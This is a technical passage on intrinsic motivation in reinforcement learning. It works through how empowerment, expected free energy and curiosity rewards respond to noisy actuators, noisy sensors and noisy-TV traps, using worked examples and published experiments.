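$$\mathfrak{E}=\log_2\!\Big(1+(1-\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon^{\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)}\Big)$$

To compute empowerment over several steps, the algorithm treats each sequence of actions as a single action. Five actions over five steps make 3,125 sequences, and the computation in Jung and colleagues' version grows with the square of that number. They computed empowerment for a taxi that picks up and drops off a passenger on a 5-by-5 grid. A fifth of the taxi's moves went in a random direction. In the states they plotted, three-step empowerment ranged from 1.55 to 2.75 nats, or about 5 to 16 effective outcomes. It was higher in the middle of the grid than in the corners, and it rose near a waiting passenger, where the taxi had one more thing it could change.

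### Slipping wheels, bad switches and bad sensors

The figures in this and the next two sub-sections are calculated from the formula unless a source is named. A robot that can move one cell north, south, east or west has an empowerment of 2 bits if all four moves are reliable. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) gives the same figure for an agent on an open grid.

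On ice, the robot makes the intended move 70% of the time and each of the other three moves 10% of the time. If it chooses its four moves equally often, it is still equally likely to end up in any of the four cells, so $H(S')$ is still 2 bits. But even when its choice is known, 1.36 bits of uncertainty remain about where it goes, so its empowerment drops to 0.64 bits, equivalent to about 1.6 reliable options. If the ice scatters it equally in all four directions, whatever it tries, both entropies are 2 bits and its empowerment is zero.

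A switch that should turn a lamp on or off but does the opposite 10% of the time gives an agent about 0.53 bits of empowerment, compared with 1 bit for a perfect switch. A switch that does the opposite 90% of the time also gives 0.53 bits, since the agent can use it backwards. Empowerment drops to zero only when the switch is wrong half the time. Unpredictability lowers empowerment, but a device that reliably does the wrong thing doesn't, as long as the agent's model of the device is right.

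Sensor noise lowers empowerment just as actuator noise does. If the robot's wheels are perfect but its position sensor gives the right cell 70% of the time and each of the three wrong cells 10% of the time, its empowerment is again 0.64 bits. With both faults at once, the reading matches the intended move 52% of the time, and empowerment falls to 0.24 bits. Expected free energy, by contrast, can reward actuator noise through its epistemic value but penalises sensor noise through its ambiguity term.

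Empowerment also depends on whether the robot can tell when its sensor has failed. Suppose the sensor works half the time and otherwise reports one of the four cells at random. The robot cannot tell which readings are random, and its empowerment is 0.45 bits. If the sensor instead goes blank half the time, the robot can tell when it has failed, and its empowerment is 1 bit.

A sensor can also fail before the agent acts, leaving it unsure what situation it is in. In an example from a 2014 paper by Salge and colleagues, an agent that does not know its position on an endless grid has no empowerment, because no action makes any particular later reading more likely. Better information about the starting state can raise empowerment and never lowers it, a rule that Salge and colleagues credit to a 2010 doctoral thesis by Capdepuy. For example, if moving a lamp switch up turns the lamp on in half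 of all houses and off in the other half, an agent that knows which kind of house it is in has 1 bit of empowerment, and an agent that doesn't know has none.

The second agent could learn how the switch is wired by pressing it once, which would raise its empowerment to one bit. A broken switch, which sets the lamp at random, also scores zero, but pressing it never raises the score. The two switches look alike before the first press, so an agent that simply goes where empowerment is highest avoids both. Salge and colleagues note that a place with a real source of noise and a place the agent has barely explored can both seem uncontrollable, although exploring the second would benefit the agent in the long run.

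Jung and colleagues worked around this by raising the score of actions whose effects the agent's model could not yet predict. The more uncertain the prediction, the closer they moved the score to empowerment's maximum possible value. This made an agent explore while it learned to swing up a pendulum. The pendulum was deterministic, however, so the experiment did not test whether the correction could distinguish what the model had not yet learned from noise that learning could not remove.

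### Static, random channels and channels of the agent's choice

If the robot with four reliable moves is in a room with a television showing static, its empowerment stays at 2 bits. The television shows one of eight pictures at random in each frame, and the robot sees it through a camera separate from its position sensor. The static adds 3 bits to the uncertainty about what the robot will observe, and the same 3 bits to the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. Empowerment is the difference between the two, so the number of pictures doesn't affect it.

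Salge and colleagues describe a box experiment by Klyubin and colleagues that had a similar result without the randomness. Being able to see the box changed the agent's empowerment only when the agent could also push it. The static does affect empowerment if it interferes with a sensor that the agent uses to follow its own movements. It then counts as sensor noise and lowers empowerment as worked out above.

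If the agent leaves the random-channel remote alone, the television stays on the current channel. If the agent presses the button, the television jumps to one of $n$ channels at random, possibly the current one. The agent controls only whether a jump takes place, so its empowerment can't exceed 1 bit. It is below 1 bit because a jump sometimes lands on the current channel. The closed form above applies with $\varepsilon=1/n$ and gives 0.32 bits for two channels, 0.72 for eight, 0.96 for a hundred and 0.99 for a thousand. If the remote always skipped the current channel, empowerment would be exactly 1 bit with any number of channels.

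A remote that lets the agent choose among $n$ channels gives it $\log_2 n$ bits of empowerment, which is 3 bits for eight channels and nearly 10 for a thousand. The table shows how these values follow from the two entropies.

| Situation | Variety $H(S')$ | Unpredictability $H(S'\mid A)$ | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four reliable moves | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| The same moves, with static from eight pictures | 5 | 3 | 2 |
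| Remote that jumps at random among eight channels | 2.07 | 1.35 | 0.72 |
| Remote that selects any of eight channels | 3 | 0 | 3 |

### The controllable toy

Empowerment gives no reward for watching static and little for setting off random events. However, an empowerment agent can get stuck on an object with many settings that it can choose at will. A reliable remote for eight channels scores 3 bits, while four reliable moves score 2 bits, even if nothing on the channels is useful. If the remote picks a random wrong channel 10% of the time, it still scores 2.25 bits.

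Looking further ahead does not remove the attraction either. On an open floor, an agent with five steps can reach 61 cells, which gives it 5.93 bits. Suppose it starts beside a panel that sets the television to any of the eight channels in one step, and it can see the screen from wherever it goes. It can press first and still walk up to four steps, or walk all five without pressing, so it can reach 348 combinations of cell and channel, or 8.44 bits. The agent prefers the panel for the same reason that it prefers a box it can push, and the formula has no term for whether either object is useful. Researchers usually present the preference for the box as a sign that empowerment picks out interesting objects.

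Belikov writes in the research agenda *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026) that an agent driven by empowerment can get stuck flipping a switch with many settings, much as an agent driven by prediction error can get stuck watching a noisy TV. He compares it to people who cannot stop playing computer games, which offer many states and respond predictably. He thinks that every reward based on information has a trap like this and that changing the agent alone probably won't remove it.

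Two of his examples need no device. In the first, an agent has a notebook. If it can write any of $K$ symbols at each of $k$ steps and read them later, it can score $k\log K$ by writing at random, because the page records exactly what it wrote. In the second, two agents exchange messages, and each replies to a given message in a fixed way. Both can score the logarithm of the number of possible messages without saying anything useful. Salge and colleagues had noticed an extreme version of the notebook example, in which an agent that could sense all its past actions would have the same maximal empowerment everywhere, so the score could no longer guide it.

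Belikov distinguishes empowerment proper from the mutual information that the agent's actual behaviour achieves, which many learning systems use as a stand-in. An agent rewarded for the empowerment of its state can stay beside the panel without ever touching it, but one rewarded for the achieved mutual information has to keep changing channels.

As a remedy, Belikov proposes changing the environment so that each action uses up some energy. When the supply falls below a critical level, the agent's controls become noisy or some actions stop working. This raises $H(S'\mid A)$ and lowers empowerment, so a far-sighted agent should leave the toy in time to recharge. Belikov suggests experiments to test this but reports no results. The agent would have to add up its empowerment over a long future, because one that looks only a few steps ahead would not detect the problem until its energy was nearly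 gone. Even then, scarcity would only interrupt the play, because the toy would still be the most rewarding place to go once the agent had recharged. Belikov himself predicts a cycle in which the agent forages, plays and returns to base.

He also suggests that other agents could help, since their interference makes a toy harder to control. But he admits that this fails if they behave predictably, or if each agent keeps to its own toy.

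### Continuous systems need some noise

Noise that blurs the effects of an agent's actions lowers empowerment, but without any such noise, empowerment in continuous systems is infinite. If an action can be any real number and a sensor measures its effect with perfect precision, a single action can carry unlimited information.

For a single action and a single reading, the standard model is $S'=gA+Z$, where $g$ is how strongly the reading responds to the action and $Z$ is bell-curve noise with variance $N$. If the variance of the actions can be at most $P$, then

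$$\mathfrak{E}=\tfrac12\ln\Big(1+\frac{g^2P}{N}\Big)$$

The fraction is the signal strength divided by the noise strength. $N$ includes noise in the motors, the surroundings and the sensor, whereas transition noise is part of the signal in the epistemic value of a linear-Gaussian system. With $g^2P=1$, empowerment is 0.11 nats for a noise variance of 4, 0.35 for a variance of 1 and 2.31 for a variance of 0.01. Both the noise and the limit $P$ are needed to keep empowerment finite, because without the limit the agent could drown out any noise by acting more forcefully.

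With several actions and readings, $g$ becomes a matrix that depends on the state. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, train neural networks to learn this matrix from experience. They then split the matrix into independent directions and divide the available power among them, starting with the direction that responds most strongly.

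Simulations of physical systems usually contain no noise, so researchers have to add it. Jung and colleagues used a finite set of actions, which keeps empowerment finite even without noise. But if every action sequence ends in a slightly different place, every state gets the same maximum score, so the score still can't guide the agent. They therefore added a little Gaussian noise to the predicted outcomes and interpreted it as the limited precision of real motors and sensors. With three-step sequences of five actions and a noise variance of 0.01, their agent swung a pendulum up and balanced it without any reward, in nearly the same way as a controller designed for that goal.

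They found suitable noise levels by trial and error and say that they have no principled way of choosing them. The level matters because it changes the score. If two actions land one unit apart and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, empowerment is practically 1 bit. It would be the same if the actions landed ten units apart, so the score doesn't reflect how different the results are. With a standard deviation of 0.5, empowerment is 0.49 bits, and with 5 it is less than 0.01 bits, because the noise hides the difference between the actions.

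Often only the ranking of states matters, since the agent just needs to know which one is best. Daubt and Redder (2026), in *C-STEP*, argue that small noise of equal size everywhere does not affect the ranking. If the noise has standard deviation $\epsilon$, then

$$\mathfrak{E}(s)\approx\max_{p(a)}h(S'\mid s)-\ln\big(\epsilon\sqrt{2\pi e}\big)$$

where $h$ is the version of entropy for continuous quantities. The second term is the same in every state, so they drop it. What remains is largest when the agent spreads its outcomes evenly over everything it can reach, and it equals the logarithm of the volume of that region. They used the collision-free part of this volume to scale the reward of a simulated drone. The drone reached its goal in 99 of 100 test maps with their most cautious setting, against 82 without the added term. They did not vary the noise, so this result does not test the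 argument about ranking.

The argument requires noise that is both small and equal everywhere. If the noise is equal everywhere but large, the ranking of states can change. Suppose the agent's actions affect one direction with a strength of 3 in one state, and two directions with a strength of 2 each in another. With $P=1$ and a noise variance of 0.1 in each direction, the second state has the higher empowerment, 4.39 bits against 3.25. With a noise variance of 10, the first state has the higher empowerment, 0.46 bits against 0.26, because strong noise favors one powerful effect over two weaker ones. Salge and colleagues found a similar change when they varied the power limit of a pendulum. Raising the power limit has the same effect on the formula as lowering the noise. With weak actuators, the upright position scored much higher than hanging down. With strong ones, the hanging position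 became attractive too, and in some cases the pendulum stayed there.

The second condition fails wherever some ground is more slippery than the rest. Suppose an agent on a frozen lake can reach any point on a 4-metre line, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. On a path it can reach any point on only a 2-metre line, but with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. By volume alone, the lake scores higher, at 1.39 nats against 0.69. With the noise terms included, the path scores higher, at 3.88 nats against 2.27. A designer who drops the noise term therefore removes the agent's reason to keep off the ice.

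### Fixed plans and plans that can react

Empowerment calculated over several steps can include control that is absent from any single step. In Belikov's example, an agent presses 0 or 1 twice, and a display then shows whether the two presses differed. The agent learns nothing about the display from either press alone, but the two together determine it, so empowerment over both steps is 1 bit.

Most researchers compute this kind of empowerment in *open loop*, where the agent picks a whole sequence of actions in advance and observes only the final result. In *closed loop*, it can observe the result of each action before choosing the next. In a deterministic world that the agent knows, the two give the same value, because the agent can already predict the intermediate results. With noise, though, an agent following a fixed sequence cannot correct for an action that goes wrong.

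A small example, which is again arithmetic from the formula and not a published result, is a lamp that starts off.

 

The agent has two steps, and at each one it can command "on", command "off" or leave the lamp alone. A command puts the lamp in the commanded state 90% of the time and in the opposite state 10% of the time. If the agent leaves the lamp alone, its state doesn't change.

The agent can keep the lamp off with certainty by doing nothing. A fixed plan can turn it on at most 90% of the time, because a second "on" command repairs a failure in 9% of runs and undoes a success in another 9%. By the closed form above, the agent's open-loop empowerment is 0.76 bits however many steps it has. An agent that looks at the lamp after the first command repeats the command only if it failed, and so succeeds 99% of the time. Its closed-loop empowerment is 0.96 bits with two steps and 0.99 with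 three. An agent that relies on the open-loop figure will therefore avoid slippery places more than it needs to, especially where it could see a slip and recover.

It is unclear how much feedback matters in practice. Capdepuy gave an example in which feedback raises empowerment, but Salge and colleagues expected it to make little difference in most scenarios and to require much more computation. Many of the worlds they discuss are deterministic, so feedback cannot help there. Zhao and colleagues class the learned estimator that Mohamed and Rezende published in 2015 as open-loop and two later ones as closed-loop.

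Closed-loop empowerment also needs a careful definition, because an agent that reacts to noise can seem to control it. Belikov describes a dealer who draws random cards and stacks them on a table while a robot waves left for each red card and right for each black one. After ten cards, anyone who looks at the stack can work out all ten movements. The mutual information between the robot's actions and the final state is therefore 10 bits, although the robot had no effect on the cards. A robot could earn a reward in the same way by copying the static on a television that keeps a recording.

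One correction is to count only the part of each action that the robot's latest observations did not determine. The copying robot then scores zero, but Belikov notes that the corrected quantity is no longer a mutual information and can be negative. If the dealer takes each card away after showing it, the score is −1 bit per card. Another option he describes is to have the agent choose a whole plan $U$ at the start, including how it will react to what it sees, and to measure the mutual information $I(U;S_k\mid s_0)$ between the plan and the final state. The stack of cards is equally random under every plan, so the robot's empowerment over it is zero.

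## One noisy system scored by every objective

A cart runs on a straight track, and the agent driving it knows that it starts at position 0. The agent sends a command $A$. The cart moves by that amount plus a random slip, and a sensor then reads the new position $S$ with a random error:

$$S=A+W,\quad W\sim\mathcal N(0,Q)\qquad\qquad O=S+Z,\quad Z\sim\mathcal N(0,R)$$

$W$ and $Z$ follow bell curves centred on zero. $Q$ is the variance of the slip, which is actuator noise, and $R$ is the variance of the sensor noise. The variance of the commands is at most 4. The agent already knows $Q$ and $R$, so more driving would not improve its forecasts. All the figures for this cart are original calculations from the formulas in the preceding sections, not results from published experiments.

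Every command to the same cart has the same epistemic value, because the system is linear and its noise is fixed. Separating the objectives therefore requires the agent to choose between carts. One is good, one has wheels that slip, and one has a blurry sensor.

| | Good cart | Slipping cart | Blurry cart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actuator noise $Q$, sensor noise $R$ | 1, 1 | 5, 1 | 1, 5 |
| Expected squared error | 2 | 6 | 6 |
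| Epistemic value (nats) | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Empowerment (nats) | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

The expected squared error is $Q+R$, the reward a prediction-error agent still earns after it has learned everything. The epistemic value is $\tfrac12\ln(1+Q/R)$, the formula Koudahl and colleagues give for an agent that knows where it starts. Empowerment is $\tfrac12\ln\big(1+4/(Q+R)\big)$, the capacity of a Gaussian channel with a power limit of 4.

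Prediction error and empowerment both depend on the total noise $Q+R$, so each is the same for the slipping cart and the blurry one. A prediction-error agent prefers either of them to the good cart, and an empowerment agent avoids both. Epistemic value depends on the ratio $Q/R$, so an agent that seeks it ranks the slipping cart first and the blurry one last. If $Q$ and $R$ were both 10, epistemic value would still be 0.35 nats, as for the good cart, but squared error would rise to 20 and empowerment would fall to 0.09 nats.

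An agent rewarded by negative log-probability instead of squared error ranks the carts the same way, at 1.77, 2.31 and 2.31 nats. An agent rewarded for information about its model's parameters scores all three carts zero, because it already knows those parameters.

### How much variety the agent wants

Epistemic value is only part of expected free energy. Suppose the agent also prefers readings near the position it is aiming for, and its preferences form a bell curve of variance $V$ around that position. Leaving out a constant that is the same for every cart, its expected free energy is

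$$G=-\tfrac12\ln\Big(1+\frac QR\Big)+\frac{Q+R}{2V}$$

The second term penalizes readings that land away from the target, and a larger $V$ makes the penalty weaker. With $V=100$, the agent tolerates readings about 10 units off, and with $V=2$, only about 1.4 units off. Lower scores are better, and scores are comparable only within a row.

| Expected free energy (nats) | Good cart | Slipping cart | Blurry cart |
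|---|---|---|---|
| $V=100$ | −0.34 | −0.87 | −0.06 |
| $V=2$ | 0.15 | 0.60 | 1.41 |

The tolerant agent chooses the slipping cart, and the strict agent chooses the good one. To find where the preference changes, consider a small increase in $Q$. Each extra unit of actuator noise improves the score by $1/\big(2(Q+R)\big)$ through the information and worsens it by $1/(2V)$ through the missed target. The two are equal when

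$$Q+R=V$$

The agent therefore prefers more actuator noise until the total noise variance reaches its preferred value, $V$, and less noise beyond that. With a sensor noise variance of 1, the tolerant agent prefers a slip variance of 99 and the strict agent prefers a slip variance of 1. If the sensor noise variance alone exceeds $V$, the agent prefers no slip.

The rule is about small changes, so it does not settle every choice between two carts. An agent with $V=4$ and a sensor noise of 1 would ideally have a slip variance of 3. If it can only choose between 1 and 5, it chooses 5, which has the lower score (−0.15 against −0.10). The slipping cart beats the good cart whenever $V$ is above about 3.6. If the agent misses its target by $m$, every cart's score rises by $m^2/(2V)$, so the ranking does not change.

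Sensor noise has no such threshold. For any $V$, raising $R$ makes the score worse, because it makes the readings less informative and more spread out. The one exception is the limit in which the wheels never slip and the agent has no preference, where sensor noise does not affect the score.

The threshold changes if the agent has preferences over positions instead of readings. *Sophisticated Inference* (2020), by Karl Friston and colleagues, defines expected free energy this way, as risk over states plus ambiguity. In the cart example, the agent then prefers more actuator noise until $Q$ alone reaches $V$, however noisy the sensor is. With $V=2$ and a sensor noise of 1, it prefers a slip variance of 2, while an agent with preferences over readings prefers 1.

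### Two parts of the same information

Epistemic value and empowerment rank the slipping cart differently because they measure two different parts of one quantity. The reading $O$ carries some information about the command and the position together. One can count it in two orders, either the position first and then whatever the command adds, or the command first and then whatever the position adds:

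$$I(S;O)+I(A;O\mid S)=I(A;O)+I(S;O\mid A)$$

This is the chain rule for mutual information, and it always holds. In the cart, the command affects the reading only by moving the cart. Once the position is known, the command says nothing more about the reading, so $I(A;O\mid S)$ is zero and

$$I(S;O)=I(A;O)+I(S;O\mid A)$$

Empowerment is the maximum of the first term on the right over all ways of choosing commands. The second term is the average epistemic value of a command, which in the cart is the same for every command. The left side is the information that an observer who didn't know which command the agent had sent would gain from the reading.

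When the commands follow a bell curve with a variance of 4, the total for the good cart is 0.90 nats, with 0.55 from the command and 0.35 from the slip. The total for the slipping cart is 1.15 nats, with 0.26 from the command and 0.90 from the slip (the parts do not add up exactly because of rounding). The total for the blurry cart is 0.35 nats, with 0.26 from the command and 0.09 from the slip. Actuator noise thus raises the total but lowers the part that the agent controls, while sensor noise lowers both parts.

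The condition fails if the command can affect the reading other than through the hidden state. For example, if the cart's display shows the last command the agent typed, it carries information about the command even to someone who knows exactly where the cart is. A designer can restore the condition by including the display's contents in the hidden state.

The identity also shows where empowerment counts ambiguity. The uncertainty that remains about a reading once the command is known has two sources, which are the sensor and the agent's uncertainty about the position:

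$$H(O\mid A)=H(O\mid S)+I(S;O\mid A)$$

Empowerment is $H(O)-H(O\mid A)$ at the best choice of commands, so it equals the variety of the readings minus both the ambiguity and the average epistemic value. Both objectives penalize ambiguity, but expected free energy rewards epistemic value and empowerment penalizes it.

### An uncertain start, and information that the agent can use

So far the agent has known its starting position, so the only thing it could learn from a reading was how far the cart had just slipped. Now suppose its belief about the start has a variance of 4. The epistemic value rises to $\tfrac12\ln\big(1+(4+Q)/R\big)$, and it too has two parts:

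$$\tfrac12\ln\Big(1+\frac{4+Q}{R}\Big)=\tfrac12\ln\Big(1+\frac{4}{Q+R}\Big)+\tfrac12\ln\Big(1+\frac QR\Big)$$

The first part is information about where the cart started, and the second is information about the slip. The first part equals empowerment in the first table, 0.55 nats for the good cart and 0.26 for each of the other two, because an unknown start and an unknown command reach the sensor in the same way and each kind of noise obscures them equally. An agent that sought only information about its start would choose the good cart. The total is 0.90 nats for the good cart, 1.15 for the slipping cart and 0.35 for the blurry cart, so an agent that seeks information about its current position still chooses the slipping cart.

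The uncertain start also lowers empowerment, to 0.26 nats for the good cart and 0.17 for each of the other two.

Whether the information is useful depends on what the agent can do with it. Suppose the agent wants to bring the cart to a target and can send a second command of any size after seeing the first reading. It uses the reading to estimate the cart's position and corrects for the error, but the second move slips as much as the first.

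| | Good cart | Slipping cart | Blurry cart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance from target, without the reading | 6.00 | 14.00 | 6.00 |
| Squared distance from target, with the reading | 1.83 | 5.90 | 3.50 |
| Improvement from the reading | 4.17 | 8.10 | 2.50 |
| Epistemic value (nats) | 0.90 | 1.15 | 0.35 |

The slipping cart has the highest epistemic value, and the reading helps most there because there is more error to correct. But the slipping cart still ends up furthest from the target. Epistemic value ranks the carts by how much a reading would help the agent, which can be the wrong way to choose one. A higher epistemic value also doesn't mean that the agent ends up less uncertain. With a known start, the variance left in its belief about the position after the reading is 0.50 for the good cart and 0.83 for each of the others, although a reading from the slipping cart provides almost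 ten times as much information as one from the blurry cart.

Control engineers have long studied when a controller should act in order to learn. Corva traces this work to Feldbaum, who noticed that a controller of an uncertain process must both steer the process and probe it to improve later steering. Bar-Shalom and Tse then studied linear systems with quadratic costs, such as the squared distance used here. They argued that the best controller can treat its estimate as the true state if and only if its actions do not affect the accuracy of later estimates. Derpich and Yüksel later found a flaw in the proof of the "only if" direction and gave a counterexample, in which the best controller treats its estimate as the true state even though its actions do affect accuracy.

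The cart meets the condition because no command makes the next reading more accurate. The agent gets that reading whatever it does, so it has no reason to send a command just to learn something. A sensor whose accuracy varied along the track, like the one in Corva's maze, could give it a reason if it had time to use what it learned.

Information is also useful when it concerns something that stays the same. *Sophisticated Inference* describes a simulated rat in a maze with 64 locations, some of which could deliver an unpleasant stimulus, though the rat did not know which. With no preferred location, the rat visited nearly every place in 64 moves. When Friston and colleagues removed the information term from its objective, the rat discovered that its starting location was safe, returned there after one move and stayed, so it learned nothing about the rest of the maze. They then restored the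 information term and gave the rat a preference for the centre. After four visits of eight moves each, it could plan the shortest safe path to the centre, and it had explored only the region around that path.

What the rat learned on one visit was still true on the next, but each slip of the cart is a new random event, so knowing its size is useful only until the agent has corrected for it. A state's epistemic value does not depend on whether the agent will have another chance to act.

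### Is empowerment a special case of active inference?

Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, writes that maximising empowerment is "closely related" to minimising expected free energy. He argues that, without preferences, an agent that minimises expected free energy maximises the mutual information between states and observations. He adds that an agent that chooses its actions also chooses how the states change, so in effect it maximises the mutual information between actions and observations, which is the quantity used in empowerment.

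The second step requires $I(S;O\mid A)$ to be zero, by the identity above. This holds when the agent knows its starting state and its actions always work, because it then knows which state each action leads to. For a cart with no slip and a sensor noise of 1, both sides equal 0.80 nats. On the slipping cart, most of the information about the position is unrelated to the command.

The second step also requires the agent to compute the mutual information across a mixture of actions, whereas active inference agents usually score one policy at a time. On the cart with no slip, each single command has an epistemic value of zero, so an active inference agent without preferences would have no reason to choose this cart over one with the same sensors but no controls, while an empowerment agent would.

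Kiefer also quotes a stronger claim from *Sophisticated Inference*, that "empowerment is a special case of active inference, when we can ignore risk", meaning when all policies are equally risky. The slipping cart and the blurry cart test this claim because their readings have the same spread, and so the same risk over outcomes for any $V$. Expected free energy still favours the slipping cart by 0.80 nats, the difference in ambiguity, but the two carts have the same empowerment.

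The claim is partly right, because it concerns a related quantity, the *generalised free energy*. This is the average expected free energy of the policies minus the entropy of the agent's distribution over policies, so minimising it favours keeping many policies in play. Without the risk term, it equals the ambiguity minus the policy entropy. With commands of variance 4, the negative of this is $\tfrac12\ln(4/R)$, which is 0.69 nats for the good cart, 0.69 for the slipping cart and −0.11 for the blurry one. Slipping wheels don't change this value, so it does not match empowerment in general. The two are close if the wheels never slip and the sensor is precise. For example, both are 3.00 nats with no slip and a sensor noise of 0.01.

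Both assumptions are needed. If the wheels never slip, the only uncertainty left after a command comes from the sensor, so $H(O\mid A)$ equals the ambiguity. If the sensor is precise, the readings are as varied as the commands, so the policy entropy can replace $H(O)$. Kiefer makes the second substitution in his derivation, where he writes the mutual information as $H(\pi)-H(o\mid\pi)$, although his earlier definition requires $H(o)$ in place of $H(\pi)$. The printed formula would give the slipping cart and the blurry cart −0.20 nats each, but mutual information cannot be negative. He concludes from this derivation that an empowerment agent has a drive to avoid ambiguity, which is correct for noisy sensors even without the substitution.

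Minimising risk can also work directly against empowerment. A proof in the appendix of *Sophisticated Inference* splits the average risk of the policies into the risk of their mixture and the mutual information between policies and outcomes. Suppose the cart's driver prefers readings near 0 but draws its commands from a bell curve with a variance of 4. On the good cart, 0.55 nats of its average risk is then mutual information, which an empowerment agent tries to maximise. Friston and colleagues conclude that policies and outcomes become independent when the free energy reaches its lower bound. The agent then ends up with the outcomes it prefers whichever policy it follows, whereas an empowerment agent wants its outcomes to depend on its actions as much as possible.

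### One framework for several objectives

A more modest claim is that the objectives can share the same machinery. In *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*, Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018) split active inference into separate steps. For each possible sequence of actions, the agent first forms beliefs about future sensor readings, hidden states and the parameters of its model. An objective then uses those beliefs to score each sequence. Finally, a *softmax* rule turns the scores into probabilities, so that higher-scoring sequences are more likely. Biehl and colleagues show that empowerment or another intrinsic motivation can replace expected free energy in the second step without changing the others.

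The framework assumes, as the identity does, that future readings do not depend on actions once the hidden states are known. It does not require the objectives to agree. If two agents with the same beliefs choose among the three carts by a softmax rule, where each probability is proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$, the agent that scores carts by epistemic value picks the slipping cart 49% of the time, and the agent that scores them by empowerment picks it 30% of the time.

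The two objectives also use those beliefs over different periods. Epistemic value concerns the readings that the chosen actions will produce. In the framework of Biehl and colleagues, the empowerment score of an action is the control the agent would have after taking it. An agent that chooses a cart by empowerment therefore compares what it could do with each cart later, even if it never sends a command.

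They also include *predictive information*, the mutual information between earlier and later sensor readings. For two readings from a cart that starts at a known position and receives fixed commands, it is 0.09 nats for the good cart, 0.24 for the slipping cart and 0.01 for the blurry one. Like epistemic value, it is highest for the slipping cart, because a slip shifts both readings while each sensor error affects only one.

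Biehl and colleagues mostly leave out preferences, since these encode outside goals, and treat the rest of expected free energy as its intrinsic part. This intrinsic score is minus the ambiguity plus the information gained about the model's parameters. The carts' parameters are known, so the information gain is zero and the score is −1.42 nats for the good and slipping carts and −2.22 for the blurry one. An agent that maximizes this score avoids the blurry sensor but is indifferent to wheel slip, whereas an agent that uses the full expected free energy and has no preference between readings chooses the slipping cart.

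The difference comes from the entropy of the predicted readings, which is part of both epistemic value and risk. Biehl and colleagues remove the whole risk term, including this entropy. Making the preferences flat removes only the agent's liking for particular readings, so the entropy remains and rewards actuator noise. Two experimenters could both say they tested active inference without preferences and still see their agents make different choices.

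## Experiments on the noisy-TV trap with curiosity-driven learners

The drivers of the three carts knew how noisy each cart was, but a curious agent usually has to find out where the noise is, because it learns its model of the world while it explores. Until 2018 the noisy television was mostly a thought experiment about such learners. That year Burda and colleagues trained agents on prediction error alone in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari video games. They saw no sign of the trap in the games, so they built an environment that contained it.

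### A television in a maze

The maze had nine rooms, and the agent started in the room furthest from the goal. It could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. The maze's only reward was 1 point for reaching the goal. An agent with only this reward never found the goal, whereas an agent that was also rewarded for prediction error typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent one more action, which changed the channel at random.

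Burda and colleagues found that learning slowed drastically when the agent controlled a noisy television, whichever of two encodings they applied to the images before forecasting them. One encoding passed each image through a network with fixed random weights. The other used *inverse dynamics features*, which come from training a network to work out which action the agent took between two successive images, so the encoding keeps mainly what the agent can affect.

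In long runs, the agents sometimes learned to leave the television and reach the goal consistently. They still earned a point for reaching the goal, which helped. An agent driven by curiosity alone would have had less reason to do so.

### Random network distillation

Random network distillation, which Burda and colleagues published later in 2018, still rewards error but takes the randomness out of the prediction task. It works as follows:

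1. Create a *target* network with random weights and never train it.
2. Pass each new observation through the target and through a second network, the *predictor*.
3. Reward the agent with the squared distance between the two outputs.
4. Train the predictor to reduce that distance on the observations the agent has collected.

The target always gives the same output for the same image, so the predictor learns from outputs without noise. The designer can also give the predictor a structure capable of matching the target. This removes two of the four causes of error that Burda and colleagues list, a random target and an inadequate model. The remaining error comes mostly from unfamiliarity, because the predictor does worse on images unlike those it has trained on.

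"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" tested its method on Atari games with *sticky actions*, a form of actuator noise in which the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of the one it just chose. The comparison was an otherwise identical agent whose predictor had to forecast the next observation. In Montezuma's Revenge, this second agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. Near the boundary it could not predict whether one more step would take it across, so its prediction error there never went away. It scored 400 points, against 8,152 for random network distillation and 2,497 for an agent with no exploration bonus. In Private Eye the scores, in the same order, were 33, 8,666 and 105. In Venture, Gravitar and Pitfall! the two curious agents did about equally well.

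The doorway is an example of how an agent can find a noisy TV even when the noise is the same everywhere. Sticky actions are as likely at the doorway as in the middle of a room, but in the middle of a room they change the next picture only slightly. At the doorway they determine which of two very different pictures comes next.

Random network distillation avoids this trap because both rooms soon become familiar. A coin flip would also become familiar, since it has only two outcomes. A screen that never shows the same pattern twice is harder, because every frame is new to the predictor. In the half-noisy grid of *Curiosity-Critic*, an agent with random network distillation on the screen's pixels fell into the trap much as an ordinary prediction-error agent did. A version that used only the agent's position did better, but late in training it still spent 47% of its time in the noisy half. Its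 reward depended on how familiar a position was, regardless of whether there was anything to learn there.

### Subtracting the predicted noise

Another remedy is to estimate how much of the error is noise and take it out of the reward. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022), in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, call agents that do this *aleatoric mapping agents*. Their forecasting network has two outputs, a mean $\hat\mu$ and a variance $\hat\sigma^2$ for each pixel of the next observation $x$. Training minimises

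$$\frac{(x-\hat\mu)^2}{\hat\sigma^2}+\lambda\ln\hat\sigma^2$$

A large predicted variance shrinks the first term but increases the second, so the network benefits from predicting a large variance only where its errors are large. The agent's reward for each pixel is then

$$(x-\hat\mu)^2-\eta\,\hat\sigma^2$$

The designer sets both $\lambda$ and $\eta$, and a little calculus shows how they work together. If the average squared error on a noisy pixel is $E$, the training loss is smallest at $\hat\sigma^2=E/\lambda$. Once the network has learned this, the average reward for watching the pixel is

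$$E\Big(1-\frac{\eta}{\lambda}\Big)$$

With $\eta$ and $\lambda$ both at 1, static earns no reward on average. Doubling $\eta$ makes the average reward negative, and also raising $\lambda$ to 10 leaves 80% of the error as reward. In the video game Mario, the agent with $\eta=2$ and $\lambda=10$ got as far as 1,092 without a television but only 451 with one. With $\eta=2$ and $\lambda=1$, it got as far as 616 without a television and 715 with one.

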